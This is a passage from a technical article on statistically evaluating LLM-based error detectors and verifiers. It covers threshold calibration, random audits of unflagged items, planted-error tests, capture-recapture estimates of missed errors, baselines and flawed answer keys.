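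Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for their main results on the test proofs themselves, but for their check with separate proofs they used a more cautious method from *FactTest* (2024), which applies the Neyman–Pearson principle to hallucination detection:

1. They collected 100 valid Putnam solutions to problems that were not in the test set, and had the system score each one.
2. They sorted the scores from lowest to highest and used the $k$-th as the threshold, so that the system rejects only proofs that score above it.
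3. For a limit $\tau$ on the share of valid proofs rejected, they chose the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{j=k}^{100}\binom{100}{j}(1-\tau)^j\,\tau^{100-j} \le 0.10.$$

The left side is the highest possible chance that the threshold rejects more than a share $\tau$ of valid proofs in general. For a 5% limit, $k$ is 99, so at most one of the 100 valid proofs may score above the threshold, compared with five under the obvious method.

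| Limit on valid proofs rejected | Method | Votes needed to reject | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting | more than 16 of 16 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 16 of 16 | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Voting | 15 of 16 | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 15 of 16 | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

At the 5% limit, voting can't reject anything, because at least two of the 100 valid proofs received 16 votes for rejection. OSVerify's lead therefore doesn't depend on choosing thresholds on the test set, which helped voting more than it helped OSVerify. But the test is small, so two wrong rejections among 50 valid proofs are compatible with a true wrong-rejection rate of up to about 12%.

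To limit the share of valid proofs rejected to 5%, with at most a 10% chance of exceeding that limit, this method needs at least 45 valid proofs, since $0.95^{45}$ is just under 0.10. With fewer, only a threshold that rejects nothing meets the requirement. FirstProof-Eval is too small because it has only 35 valid proofs.

To set a verifier's retention in the same way, a team needs at least 45 true findings from its own detector. Kim and colleagues' best radiology pipeline found 14 real errors in 1,000 reports, so at that rate a hospital would have to process more than 3,000 reports to collect 45. The guarantee holds only for material similar to the calibration examples. *FactTest* has an extension for inputs that differ from those examples, but a team that changes its detector should collect new findings and set the threshold again.

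### Auditing what the system left out

Reviewers who read only flagged items can't tell how many errors the system missed, no matter how many they read. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this with a comparison. Two hospitals' systems could flag identical reports even if every unflagged report were sound in the first hospital and contained an error in the second. Reviewers would see the same reports in both hospitals, so they couldn't rule out the second case. This is why recall is unknown in the radiology study.

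To measure missed errors, someone has to read a random sample of the items the detector never flagged. Also reading a separate sample of the findings the verifier rejected shows whether the detector or the verifier missed them.

If an audit finds no missed errors, the rule of three gives the highest plausible error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug trials, where a side effect may exist even if no patient in the trial had it. If a share $q$ of the items contains an error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. With no misses in 300 audited items, the true rate could still be about 1%.

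The illustrative detector leaves 8,920 items unflagged, so a 1% error rate among them would mean 89 missed errors. The system reports only 85.5 real errors, so its recall could be just under half even though the audit found no errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of all items are relevant, showing that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of all items guarantees a recall of only 50%.

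Larger audits find some misses, and a team can then estimate recall. Suppose people audit 1,000 of the unflagged items and 400 of the rejected findings:

| Illustrative figures | Total | Audited | Real errors in the sample | Estimated errors in total | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the detector never flagged | 8,920 | 1,000 | 1 | 9 | 42 |
| Findings the verifier rejected | 796.5 | 400 | 2 | 4 | 13 |

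Estimated recall is 85.5 / (85.5 + 9 + 4), or 87%. If both estimates of missed errors are set to their upper limits, recall is 61%. The wide range comes mostly from the unflagged items, where errors are rarest. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10 errors remain among the unflagged items, auditors would have to read about 2,300 of them and find no errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit that can rule out $m$ missed errors among $N_0$ unflagged items needs a sample of the order of $N_0/m$, however the items are chosen and even if the auditors also read everything the system flagged.

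A real audit shows the same difficulty. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a classifier and a language model to pick out papers on LLM benchmarks from about 1.15 million papers. The pipeline kept 14,767, and 99 of the 100 that Wang checked belonged. Wang also checked 200 of the 980,323 papers that the first classifier had dropped and found none that belonged. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the dropped papers might still belong, which is about as many papers as the whole pipeline kept. This limit is approximate because Wang sampled the same number from each year. Of the 25,079 papers that the language model left undecided, Wang checked 100 and found one that belonged. Wang warns that these checks don't prove that few papers are missing.

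Any audit depends on auditors recognising the errors they read. If they catch only 70% of them, a limit of 1% becomes 1% / 0.7, or about 1.4%. A team that uses the misses from an audit to improve its detector also needs a new random sample to measure the improved version, because the new detector will do well on the errors that prompted the change.

### Planting known errors

Random audits take a lot of work because most of the items are sound. Developers can instead plant errors and count how many the loop reports. If it reports 85 of 100 planted errors, recall on errors of that kind is between about 77% and 91%. For each of the other 15, the developers can also see whether the detector missed it or the verifier rejected it.

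The measured catch rate depends on which errors the testers plant. In Song's experiment, each text received one error of each of five types, such as a false statement or a contradiction. With the original request, GPT-5.4 caught 58% of the factual errors but only 26% of the errors where the text failed to handle important context. Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session caught 48% and 13%. A test with only factual errors would have made both reviewers look much better than they did on the full set.

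A model that plants errors, as in Song's experiment, may also tend to plant the kinds it can recognise. Errors taken from past corrections, such as bugs that developers fixed or mistakes that radiologists corrected in reports, should give more realistic tests. These still include only errors that someone noticed, so planted errors can't replace the random audit.

### Estimating misses from overlap

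Another method needs no audit of unflagged items. If two detectors search the same material and find $n_1$ and $n_2$ real errors, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch have marks. The formula assumes that the second detector is no more likely to find errors the first one found than errors the first one missed.

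This assumption fails in Song's data, where the true total is known. In their first-run reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 matched 56 and 64 planted errors, with 35 in common, so the formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. Together they had found 85, which would leave about 17. There were actually 150 errors, so they had missed 65.

With independent reviews, the overlap would have been about 24. It was 35 because some errors were easy for both models to find and others were hard for both. A large overlap makes the search look nearly complete, but it may only mean that the detectors miss the same errors. If their misses are positively correlated, the estimate is too low on average, so a low estimate is a poor reason to stop searching, though a high one is still a good reason to continue. Duplicates that a program fails to merge reduce the apparent overlap, which raises the estimate.

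Researchers have built stopping rules on more elaborate estimates of this kind. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) estimates how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find, and the cautious version of its rule uses a 95% confidence interval instead of the best estimate. The rules did well in simulations, but they rely on a sampling method designed to make the estimates possible, and running two language models over the same text doesn't provide that.

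### What to compare the loop with

A loop has more prompts, more calls and more chances to tune than a single detector, so beating a single run of the detector shows little. A fair test compares it with at least four alternatives:

- **The detector alone, with its own threshold.** A stricter detector might remove the same false alarms without a verifier.
- **One prompt that finds errors and filters them.** The prompt should contain the same definitions and exclusions as the loop's prompts. Otherwise the gain may come from better instructions, as it may have in the radiology pipeline.
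- **Voting with the same amount of compute.** This shows whether checking individual findings is better than judging the whole item more often.
- **The loop without feedback.** The second search pass still runs, but receives nothing from the first round.

All the methods being compared need thresholds set on separate data and the same limit on how many true items they lose. Equal numbers of calls don't guarantee equal compute. Song matched the number of reviews but had token counts only for the Gemini models, so the number of tokens used per error found is unknown for the others. Nie and colleagues counted the input and output tokens of every stage, including the model's reasoning.

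They also tested the verifier's effect separately by keeping the detector fixed. On Hard2Verify, they took objections from a debate among several copies of a model and compared counting votes with having OSVerify's verifier check each objection. With at most 5% of valid proofs rejected, voting caught 78.8% of the flawed proofs and the verifier caught 84.6%. Because the objections came from the same source, a better search can't explain the gain.

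### When the answer key is incomplete

Most tests compare findings with a list of known errors. When a detector finds a real error that isn't on the list, the test counts it as a false positive. Song's experiment had this problem because its list contained only the planted errors.

Suppose the answer key for the illustrative system lists only 60 of the 100 real errors, and the loop finds listed and unlisted ones equally often. Of its 85.5 true findings, 34.2 would count as false. Measured precision would be 18% instead of 30%, while measured recall would stay at 85.5%. A detector that is especially good at finding errors missing from the key would be underrated the most.

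Wrong labels can also distort the threshold. Before Nie and colleagues corrected Hard2Verify, its key listed 42 solutions as valid, five of which were flawed. One of the five relied on a theorem that doesn't exist, and another treated an upper bound as an exact value. A checker that rejected only those five would have appeared to reject 12% of the valid solutions, above even the 10% limit. To meet the limit, its developers would have had to make it less strict, and it would then have missed real errors.

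The remedy is for experts to judge every finding that doesn't match the key, without knowing which system produced it. They should do this for all the systems being compared, because correcting the key only where one system's findings differ from it favours that system. Nie and colleagues re-examined all 200 solutions, including those the key already listed as flawed.

An answer key built from several systems' findings lacks the errors that all of them missed, which makes recall look too high. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four ways of selecting studies, some using people and some using language models. All four dropped the same 209 records, or 18.5% of the total, so nobody read the full papers. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of those records. The researchers rechecked the 13 titles and abstracts and found that 11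 were clearly irrelevant, but two should have gone on to a full reading.
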